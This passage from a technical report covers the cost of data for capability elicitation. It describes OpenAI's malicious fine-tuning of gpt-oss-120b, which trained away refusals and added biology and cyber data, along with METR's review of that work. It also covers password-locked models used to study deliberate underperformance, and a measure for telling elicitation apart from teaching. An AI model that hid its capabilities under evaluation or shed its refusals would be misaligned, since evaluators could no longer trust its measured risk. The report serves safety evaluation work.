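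A second experiment trained Qwen-3-14B to summarise financial reports, and another model graded the summaries from 1 to 5. Before this training, Qwen scored 3.21. Training on 9,216 unfiltered examples raised the score to 3.77. Training on only the 4,375 examples that GoalCover rated as relevant raised it to 4.12, and adding model-written examples raised it to 4.20. Filtering helped by a similar amount on all ten kinds of report, which suggests that it mostly removed poor examples. OpenAI models did both the filtering and the grading, so shared preferences may explain some of the gain.

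The check is still worth running on a small expert dataset. With 500 examples and ten subgoals, it takes 5,000 short model calls, which cost little compared with the experts' time. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues warn that the scores are only as good as the scoring model's knowledge of the field. That could be a serious limit in a specialised area of virology.

### What dangerous domains add

Few people can write good questions about growing viruses. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. An early eWEEK account reported 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full set as 279. Of those, 172 need images, leaving 107 for text-only models. With so few qualified authors, the excluded questions are hard to replace.

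The data may itself be dangerous to hold, because demonstrations that would train a model to make a pathogen would also teach a person how to make one. The virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, withholds its prompt on evading screening and otherwise keeps to abilities already documented in public. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has released only two paired examples from its 107 evaluations. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of 542 handwritten prompts, recommends different levels of access for different users, with extra vetting for the most sensitive part.

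These precautions add costs that ordinary datasets don't have, such as secure storage and background checks. They also rule out some of the savings described above, because a team can't hire reviewers from a general platform and often can't send hazardous examples to another company's model for a coverage check.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that data on chemical and biological risks is often classified, particularly where it concerns states' use of AI. Anyone who works with this data, including reviewers, needs security clearance. There seem to be no published figures for how much this adds to the cost of a dataset.

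Finally, nobody can lawfully demonstrate some of these skills. According to the same report, researchers who study AI help with weapons development may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless proxy tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria. An expert could still write a plan for the dangerous version, but no one could test it, so any grade would rest on opinion. Cyberattack skills are easier to demonstrate and grade, because a person can legally break into a practice network and a program can confirm that they got in.

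### An illustrative budget

The following budget is an illustration based on the costs above, and nobody has published one like it. It assumes a dataset of 500 items, including the test set, and a rate of $100 an hour.

- Short questions take two hours each, as in GPQA. If only 74% survive checking, experts must write 676 to keep 500.
- Agent tasks need one successful human attempt each. METR's figures give 8.8 hours per success, counting the failed attempts. The cost of designing the tasks is extra.
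- Long professional tasks take seven hours of work, as in GDPval, plus five reviews. The length of a review is a guess of one hour.

| Type of item | Expert hours, one domain | Cost, one domain | Cost, eight domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 1,352 | $135,000 | $1.1 million |
| Agent tasks | 4,400 | $440,000 | $3.5 million |
| Long professional tasks | 6,000 | $600,000 | $4.8 million |

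The totals leave out staff salaries, recruitment, computing and the extra costs of hazardous material. They also rest on the assumptions that every domain costs the same and that no dataset is useful outside its own domain. If half the datasets could be shared across domains, the figures in the last column would fall accordingly.

A large AI company could afford any of these sums, though a university group or a small evaluator might not. Time is a problem for everyone. Twenty experts each working ten hours a week would need about seven weeks to produce the short questions for one domain and 30 weeks for the long tasks. In the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests as a minimum, the same group could supply only 800 hours. A team that commissions the data only after it receives the model will probably run out of time, so teams have to decide which skills to cover months earlier,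 before they have seen where the model fails.

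## A worked case: one model fine-tuned for biology and for cybersecurity

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained the model for biology and cybersecurity as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is the most detailed public account of a developer building elicitation data for two dangerous domains.

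OpenAI wanted to know whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left that out because they thought the model was far from High there. They also expected the elicitation gap to be small, since the model's ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks.

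Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. We can learn little from those refusal rates about an attacker who can train the refusals away.

### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study has technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the dangerous domain, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Wallace and colleagues assume this attacker can do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

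The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would also cost seven figures, about $4.2 million, if an hour rents for $2. That figure leaves out data preparation and failed experiments, so expertise probably separates this attacker from a developer more than the price of the final run does.

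Wallace and colleagues point out that assembling some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, which makes the test stricter for novice misuse. But novices could also use someone else's work. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. The study's threat model did not cover that case.

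### Two very different datasets

The first step was the same for both domains. OpenAI made a helpful-only model by giving the model an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues then combined data from several places:

- public sets of biology and chemistry questions, including the biology part of GPQA
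- internal sets, including one on tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up in the laboratory and rarely write down) made with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific
- a synthetic set for practising protocol debugging, which means finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure
- the web-browsing data that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its tool for researching questions online

OpenAI made the synthetic set because early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most in protocol debugging. An older OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into existing protocols, and gpt-oss-120b learned to identify them. This avoided paying biologists to write each example. OpenAI included the browsing data because its earlier work had found that web access substantially raised biology scores.

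The cybersecurity data was much simpler. It consisted of 264 existing capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes something to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". A program can check the flag, so grading took no expert time. The challenges covered cryptography, web applications and several other kinds of problem.

OpenAI trained the model on the high-school, college and unclassified challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. The researchers removed the challenges in Cybench, a separate public set, that overlapped with their other sets, then used the rest as a development set to decide when to stop training.

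The model could browse the web, where people post solutions to these contests. To keep it from finding them, the researchers had o3 search for sites with solutions or source code, then blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's flag or, in most cases, its name. They did not see the trained model cheat.

Contest puzzles are convenient because they can be graded automatically, but they only partly resemble real attacks. Wallace and colleagues say their set was strong on cryptography but had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. In biology, by contrast, the most important skill was easy to name, but OpenAI found good examples of it hard to get.

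Writing the test questions also took experts. For a new test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that described a failed experiment and asked what had gone wrong. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and 52 passed the quality check. Another 12 experts took the test to provide a human baseline.

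### Biology: how much came from removing refusals

OpenAI published its main biology scores as a chart. Paper Notes' online summary, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists them as percentages. Each gpt-oss row adds one step to the row above it.

| Version | Tacit knowledge | Long-form risk questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-120b | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
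| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology data added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The summary's numbers match the study's own description except on tacit knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, but in the summary it is 1.2 points behind. The expert scores are also not all calculated the same way. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, while the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

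The largest change by far is on the long-form questions, which ask directly about creating biological threats. The original model refused them all and scored zero. Once OpenAI removed the refusals, it scored 62.5%, which accounts for 87% of the total gain on that test. The model already had the knowledge, and OpenAI needed no biology examples to elicit it.

The other three tests use harmless questions that the model rarely refuses, so removing refusals changed little. The ProtocolQA score fell four points, though that may be noise. Browsing then added an average of 4.2 points across all four tests, and the biology data added another 2.2. Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the browsing tool. Because the steps came in a fixed order, we don't know how much the biology data would have helped a model without web access.

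### Protocol debugging stayed hard

ProtocolQA was the test OpenAI had targeted with synthetic data. Each question describes a common laboratory procedure with a serious error and the bad result that followed, and the test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI used 108 of these questions and had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them. The median expert scored 42%.

The model scored 26.5% before training and 28.2% after all of it, compared with 54% for the experts. The 1.7-point gain closed about 6% of the model's initial shortfall. Measured from the helpful-only model, which had dropped to 22.5%, the gain closed 18% of the shortfall. Neither percentage is strictly a recovered gap, because the experts' score is not the model's own ceiling.

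The gain from the biology data is uncertain because 2.6 points amounts to about three of the 108 questions. A score of 28% on that many questions has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way if each question counts once. The margin for the difference between two versions is somewhat smaller, since both answered the same questions.

The small gain has at least two possible explanations. Planted errors may be a poor substitute for the mistakes people actually make in the lab. Or the model may lack the knowledge it needs, in which case better debugging examples would not have helped much either. Results on TroubleshootingBench don't settle which explanation is right. Its questions are closer to real laboratory work, and the fine-tuned model fell short there as well, by 10.7 points.

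OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training text and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To check whether this had left gaps in the model's knowledge, Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two scored about the same in biology once both had been through anti-refusal training, which suggests an attacker would gain little by quickly training the model on more biology text. The researchers still list this as a possible weakness of their study, because reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it knows, and restoring the removed documents might have added more.

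They also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times and its most common answer is scored. More votes did not raise the score on the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting test. Voting can remove errors that vary between attempts, so this suggests the model made the same mistakes consistently.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing.

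### Cybersecurity: almost no improvement

Fine-tuning slightly raised the model's score on professional capture-the-flag challenges, but the new score was within the original model's margin of error. OpenAI reports that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. A challenge counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, small simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps. Four were relatively easy, but without hints every model scored 0% on all five. Wallace and colleagues expect a human professional to solve every range and most of the contest challenges, although they had no measured human baseline.

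Neither of the steps that had helped in biology was useful for cybersecurity. The original model never refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of runs, and it found something that moved the task forward in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues found that most causes of failed runs had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, mispredicted when its tools would time out, had trouble with the format of tool calls, or abandoned a promising approach and guessed. They conclude that further training on cybersecurity tasks had little to add because gpt-oss-120b had already been trained extensively as a general agent.

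This is some evidence against cybersecurity data being the bottleneck for this model. Many of these failures look spurious in the sense of METR's 2024 guidelines, but OpenAI left them in the score. The model might have scored higher with a scaffold that handled time limits and tool formats better.

The researchers did try some other methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They trained the model on successful runs by an internal forerunner of o3. They also tried having gpt-oss-120b reword those runs first, so that the examples would sound more like its own work. Neither version helped. The demonstrations came from high-school and unclassified challenges, which may be part of the reason.
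- **Choosing among possible actions.** At each step the model proposed several next actions and then picked one. The gains were minor.
- **More attempts.** They estimated how often an attacker would have to retry before solving 75% of the professional challenges, and arrived at 367 attempts.

None of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model level with o3. The estimate of 367 comes from fitting a curve to the scores:

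share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a smaller α means that the model tends to repeat the same failures. If p is 5%, reaching a 75% chance of success takes about 27 attempts when α is 1 but about 730 when α is 0.5. Because the result depends so much on α, an estimate that extends the curve far beyond the measured attempts is rough. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts could be practical for a well-funded group searching published code for flaws. Making that many attempts would be much harder for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

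### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. METR received an early draft with results for o4-mini, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from the fine-tuned o4-mini. It then questioned the researchers in a meeting. METR made 17 recommendations, including seven about elicitation and six about additional tests. It marked six of the 17 as urgent. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

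OpenAI limited the recommendations to things it could do in 14 business days with data it could obtain. At the rate used in the illustrative budget above, 20 part-time experts who were ready to start on the first day could supply 560 hours in that time, enough for about 280 short questions or 60 demonstrations of agent tasks. The limit made a large new expert-written dataset impractical, whatever the reviewers thought of the existing one.

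Several of the recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI had judged o3 below High, but o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of its four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so a better score there might have changed a model's classification.

METR therefore asked OpenAI to fine-tune on biology data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the synthetic set of faulty protocols. The training data METR saw had been about biology but could still have left the model unprepared for the one test on which the decision largely depended. A team that counts "biology" as a single domain could easily miss this gap and would see nothing wrong in a list of its datasets. The closer data raised the score by only a few points, but without it nobody could have told whether the low score was due to a lack of training on similar tasks.

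Two other urgent requests changed how we can interpret the results. OpenAI fixed problems that had inflated scores on an earlier version of ProtocolQA, then retested all the models. METR also asked how many failures were refusals, and OpenAI responded with scores for a model with only its refusals removed. Without those scores, all the improvement on the long-form questions could have looked like a gain in skill.

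METR classed five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented and the other as partly addressed. OpenAI's own table lists eight of the 17 overall as implemented, though METR reports OpenAI's count as nine. Across all reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of 12 urgent ones. It declined, for example, to apply best-of-several scaffolding to every test, because it had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain on the rest. It also kept ProtocolQA among its safety criteria when a reviewer suggested dropping it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

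The definition of High remained unresolved. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore check that the model scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but they can't tell what score would have stopped the release.

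METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. METR says its conclusions did not change.

### How far the conclusion reaches

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain. That conclusion depends heavily on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had classified as below High and which was mostly stronger than the fine-tuned model. The argument is sound only if o3's classification was correct, and METR describes o3 as close to the threshold.

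OpenAI also compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b was generally the strongest of the four in biology, by small margins on most tests, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that its release would add little to what attackers already had. They did not give the other models the same training or tools. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss-120b added, which doesn't weaken the case for release, but it leaves unknown how dangerous the other three could become.

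The researchers mention another weakness of the comparison. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last open one, open models could gradually become dangerous without any single release standing out. The researchers recommend also assessing absolute risk.

It is harder to say whether more data would have changed the result. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete, and say that data for dangerous skills needs careful selection by experts. The small gains could mean that earlier training had already brought out most of the model's ability, or that the new data was too limited to bring out the rest. One way to tell would be to train on half the data and then on all of it, and see whether the score was still rising, but Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison.

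The models are also old. The study's attacker would now start from a much stronger open model, and newer models are far better at cyberattacks. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current risk, although another team could still use the method.

### Later work on open models

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such tests as necessary before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider a wider range of changes than OpenAI tried, including merging models and editing their weights directly.

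*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, studied the removal of safeguards on a larger scale. It compared the dangerous capabilities of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after safeguards were removed. The difference grew with model size. OpenAI's results on long-form biology questions show how large that difference can be in a single model. Testers of larger models therefore have even more reason to remove refusals before spending money on domain data.

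*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies a similar threat model to AI systems built for biology rather than conversation. The assumed attacker can fine-tune the model on public biological datasets instead of having to commission worked examples from virologists. The attacker can also read information from the model's internal activity. Scale AI, whose researchers developed the tests, says this can bring out dangerous knowledge that remains in the model's hidden layers. For such models, a shortage of expert-written text may offer little protection.

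Open-weight language models have since grown much larger. Forkast reports that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is about 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. In an assessment described in the same report, K3 helped develop exploits without refusing. Removing refusals from such a model would probably add little in cybersecurity, as with gpt-oss-120b. Testers would still have to find out what further training could add, and OpenAI's small gains on a much smaller model are a poor guide to that.

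## How few examples can suffice

OpenAI's small gains with gpt-oss-120b could mean either that the datasets were too small or that the model had little capability left to elicit. Researchers can separate these explanations by deliberately hiding a skill in a model, because they then know how much there is to recover. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this with small open models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) and counted how many examples were needed to restore the skill. On some tasks, a single example recovered most of it.

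### How the researchers hid a skill

To make a password-locked model, in this case one that programs well only when the prompt contains a password, the researchers took four steps.

1. They trained a capable model, Deepseek-7B-Coder, further on GPT-4's solutions.
2. They trained a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the capable one. It did poorly but made real attempts, like a person who can only write bad demonstrations.
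3. They had both models answer the same problems.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Deepseek-7B-Coder on both sets of answers. If the password stood at the beginning and end of the prompt, the copy learned to give the capable model's answer. Otherwise it learned to give the weak model's answer.

The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained some other odd sentence, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would learn to respond only to the real password.

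The model's score with the password is the ceiling, and its score without the password is the starting point. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password, using problems that had not been used to lock it, and tested it on a third set.

### Results by task

| Task | Problems | Demonstrations | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the ceiling, mostly after very few examples |
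| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4's solutions | Close to the ceiling, mostly after very few examples |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Reference critiques | Fast early gains, then level well below the ceiling |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Correct answers | Close to the ceiling, after a few hundred examples |

On the three tasks with long answers, 512 examples did little better than four. Small sets worked best when the researchers trained on the same examples many times.

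Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because each answer contains so little information, an explanation Roger and Greenblatt also give in a post about the study. The right choice among four options gives at most two bits on average, while a worked solution shows the model the method, the style and the expected quality. A single-letter answer is also easy to memorize.

Putting examples in the prompt didn't raise the locked models' scores. The only prompts that worked contained something very close to the password. Fine-tuning clearly recovered what prompting missed, but the researchers had made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts, so the result is weak evidence about prompting in general. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues later built a tougher lock in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Prompting could still recover the hidden performance on multiple-choice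 questions, but only fine-tuning recovered the hidden programming skill.

For code critiques, the problem was the quality of the demonstrations. The capable model, which had learned to write critiques through reinforcement learning, did better than a model trained to copy the reference critiques. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the capable model's own critiques as demonstrations, the locked model came very close to the ceiling. An evaluation team can't do this in practice, because it would need samples of the performance it is trying to find.

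Weak demonstrations had a similar effect. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below their own ceiling, and more examples didn't help. They probably overtook Llama-7B because they couldn't copy all of its mistakes. Greenblatt and colleagues say this shortfall weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

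A flat learning curve can mislead a tester. If the score stops rising after 50 examples, the model may have reached the limit of its capability, or it may have learned all it can from those demonstrations. Trying a second, better source of demonstrations can help tell which.

Some of the locks may have been fragile. On two of the four tasks, training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score, and the quality of that data cannot explain the gain. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this effect could account for at most a fraction of their main results.

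### Unlocking one subject with examples from another

The researchers also tested what happens when a team has demonstrations for only part of a domain. They trained on 512 examples from one group of problems and measured the score on the others. They grouped mathematics problems by topic, such as algebra and geometry, or by difficulty, and multiple-choice questions into biology, law, STEM and miscellaneous. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on only one of the two.

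In mathematics, fine-tuning on examples from one group worked as well as fine-tuning on examples from all groups. The other tests usually showed the same pattern, though multiple-choice results varied by subject. Transfer was strong even with few examples.

This transfer might have occurred because all the subjects shared one password, so the researchers gave each subject its own. Transfer was about as strong as before, but the separate locks worked less well, with the models doing better without the password than they should have, and worse with it. One interpretation the researchers offer is that "give the right answer" remains a simpler idea for a model than "give the right answer in biology", even after training meant to separate the subjects.

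In a further test, Greenblatt and colleagues left one subject out of the locking and then fine-tuned the model on examples from it. The lock spread to that subject anyway, removing the full performance that might have made unlocking easier. The researchers describe these examples as not very effective, but their detailed results show only that unlocking took about as many examples as usual.

These results concern locks that the researchers placed on several subjects at once. They are weaker evidence about ordinary capability gaps, where a model may be bad at biology and at law for unrelated reasons.

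### Training with rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several simple methods that need a grader but no good demonstrations. In expert iteration, the locked model attempted 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts. They repeated this 50 times.

Expert iteration recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code critiques when the model's starting attempts were good enough. It did worse in mathematics when the weak model was Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution. It didn't work at all on a locked model trained to produce random text without the password.

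The model's initial accuracy matters a lot. If 1% of attempts are correct, a round of 640 yields about six correct answers, which make up about 10% of the 64 attempts used for training, so the next round should start from a better model. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, all 50 rounds together produce about three correct answers among thousands of wrong ones.

A few mediocre demonstrations can fix this. Fine-tuning first on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B, which is better than Pythia-1B but still weak, helped the reward-based training considerably. Where experts can write only rough demonstrations, this suggests paying for a few and spending the rest of the budget on grading.

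### Why a planted lock may be easier to undo

These results probably understate how many examples are needed to close an ordinary elicitation gap. The locked model had recently trained on good answers to this kind of problem, so the strong behaviour was still prominent and fine-tuning only had to make it the default. In an ordinary model, the relevant skill might be spread over many things it learned from text, and it may never have produced a complete good answer. The lock is also a simple rule about one sentence in the prompt, while an ordinary model might underperform for reasons that vary with the context.

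The reward-based experiments had another advantage that real cases may lack. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the weak model to imitate good answers, so it made some good attempts for reinforcement learning to reward, which a real model might not do.

The researchers checked part of this concern with very small models (18 million parameters), which they trained from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some models learned the skill first and the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments. Others learned both together, so the lock was not just a thin layer on top of the skill. Models that learned both together needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. This increase is modest, but the task is too simple to show how much harder a natural gap would be to close.

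Roger and Greenblatt note that a model with no reason to hold back may be easier to elicit than a password-locked one, since ordinary fine-tuning on a few domains often improves behaviour in many others. They thought it likely that 100 ideal demonstrations would close 95% of the gap even in a model that underperformed on purpose, if the task was as narrow as the mathematics problems. But a model that underperforms on purpose might control how it generalizes from its training, which password-locked models don't do.

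Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that their results are less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate underperformance. A team trying to fix an accidental failure should therefore treat "one to a few hundred examples" as an optimistic estimate.

### Surfacing a skill versus teaching one

Fine-tuning can bring out a skill the model already had or teach it a new one, and the two cases can look identical at first. A model that scores 25% on four-option questions may have no knowledge of the subject, or it may have the knowledge to answer but mishandle the format.

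Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell them apart by measuring how much the model learns from its examples. They start with the cost of an answer, which is low when the model expected the answer and high when it did not:

cost in bits = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

A model that gives the correct answer a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit. At 93%, the loss is about 0.1 bits. The loss is also the length of the message needed to send the answer to someone who has an identical copy of the model, which is why it is called "description length".

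Training then goes through n examples. The researchers record the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it for the first time. When training is over, including any further passes through the data, they measure the average cost of answers on fresh test examples. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (sum of the n recorded costs) − n × (average test cost after training)

Suppose the data consists of 100 yes/no labels, and the model starts by guessing, which gives a loss of 1 bit per label. In the first case, the model only needs to learn what the question means. After one example, the loss drops to 0.1 bits per label and stays there. The recorded losses add up to 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 bits. The final model's total loss on 100 fresh labels would be 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, so the EDL is 0.9 bits.

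In the second case, the model has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 over all 100 examples. The loss averages about 0.55 bits per example, for a total of about 55 bits. Subtracting the same 10 bits leaves an EDL of about 45 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second learned about 50 times as much information from the data.

The measure becomes more useful when a team repeats the training with different amounts of data. In the toy example, stopping after 1, 10 or 100 labels gives these values:

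| Labels used | EDL, fast case | Per label | EDL, slow case | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 45 | 0.45 |

The EDL per label falls in the fast case and rises in the slow one. Donoway and colleagues expect the same pattern in real models, where the EDL per example should fall from the start if training brings out a skill the model already has, but may rise before it falls if training teaches a new skill.

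### What the measure counts and leaves out

Memorization adds nothing to EDL. If coin tosses determine the 100 labels, the model's loss is about 1 bit per label during training and about 1 bit per fresh label afterwards, so EDL is about zero. A low EDL therefore shows that the model already had a skill only if performance also improved a lot. Otherwise, the training may have failed.

A single example can provide a lot of information when the model only has to choose among tasks it already knows how to do. Suppose a prompt could refer to any of eight equally likely tasks, each with a different answer. One correct answer then identifies the task, which provides 3 bits of information. A yes/no label provides at most 1 bit on average, so identifying the task would take at least three labels. This fits the password results, in which one long demonstration was often as effective as many short ones.

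Donoway and colleagues also model a task with many separate concepts, where the model must see at least one example of each. With 50 equally common concepts, random sampling takes about 225 examples on average to include them all. The EDL per example peaks earlier, at about 90 examples, when the model has seen about 42 of the concepts. A team that can list the concepts in advance could ask for one example of each, which in this simplified setup would take 50 examples instead of 225.

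The measure has several practical problems:

- Models often learn the answer format first. This can make the EDL per example fall even though the model is still about to learn the real skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.
- The result depends on the training settings. A slower learning rate can raise the EDL of the same model on the same data.
- With few examples, the result varies a lot depending on which ones the team happened to pick, so it should report a margin of error.
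- The theory covers supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has yet extended it to reinforcement learning.

A team also needs some domain data before it can measure anything, so EDL can help it decide whether to buy another 500 examples but not whether to buy the first 20.

### Experiments with very little training

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It found that when a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example could often elicit a large share of its best performance. Teaching the capability to a model that lacked it, to a similar level, took orders of magnitude more information.

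The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a component skill, such as multiplication, turned a task the model had to be taught into one that only required eliciting abilities it already had. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because they controlled the model's prior knowledge, they could attribute the change to it.

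Other researchers limited the number of parameters they trained instead of the number of examples. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

So few weights can't hold much new knowledge. If each one uses 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 200 bytes, about two lines of text. In practice they probably hold less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would store about 200 bits, enough to specify the right answers to 20 questions with 1,000 options each. Most of the skill must therefore have been in the model already.

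The training may still have needed many examples, since a team could use thousands of them to adjust 100 weights. The experiment also used the fully fine-tuned model's performance as the ceiling, but the pretrained model may have been capable of more.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 reasoning traces, which are records of DeepSeek R1 solving problems step by step. The 32-billion-parameter model gained a substantial part of the reasoning performance, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models gained little or got worse.

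To check whether the large model did better simply because it had more weights to train, the researchers trained a small add-on with only 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially. It seems to have had much of the reasoning skill already, while the smaller models did not.

The smaller models became better at predicting the next words of similar traces, even though their answers did not improve. EDL also measures prediction, so a model can show a positive EDL by learning to sound like a good reasoner without solving more problems. Testers should check the task score alongside EDL.

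Even twenty-nine examples may be hard to obtain. Here a stronger model wrote them, but a developer testing the most capable model in a field may have no stronger model to generate them.

### A case where the facts were missing

Company-specific knowledge is a good test of the opposite situation, because a general model has had little chance to learn it. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 193 documents, about 18 million tokens in total, covering JP1, a set of IT management programs made by their employer, Hitachi. They then used GPT-4 to turn the manuals into 12,305 question-and-answer pairs for supervised fine-tuning.

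The test consisted of ten real customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk. The model answered each question ten times, and another model checked the answers against lists of requirements drawn up with a JP1 expert. Each answer required recalling the relevant facts, reasoning from them to a conclusion, and writing a full reply.

To find out which step went wrong, the researchers tested two versions of the prompt. One included the relevant facts, and the other included the conclusions as well. If supplying the result of a step raised the score, the model had trouble with that step.

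After three passes through the documents, the trained model did as well without help as the original model did when given the facts, so training had largely fixed the recall problem. But the trained model still got only 39% of its answers right. Giving it the conclusions raised the score significantly, though not to 100%, so it had trouble with both reasoning and writing. GPT-4o, which had not trained on the documents, got over 90% right when given the conclusions.

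JP1 experts also rated answers to 20 questions. They found ten of the trained model's answers useful, compared with seven from the original model and eight from GPT-4o. None of the answers was good enough to send to a customer unchanged.

With only ten questions in the main test, the exact percentages could easily change. The researchers varied the number of training passes but not the number of documents, so fewer documents might have been enough. Still, the study shows that a large dataset can teach a model the facts of a domain without making it good at using them. Tsunokake and colleagues call the recall step "elicitation", but by this report's definitions, much of what their training did was teaching.

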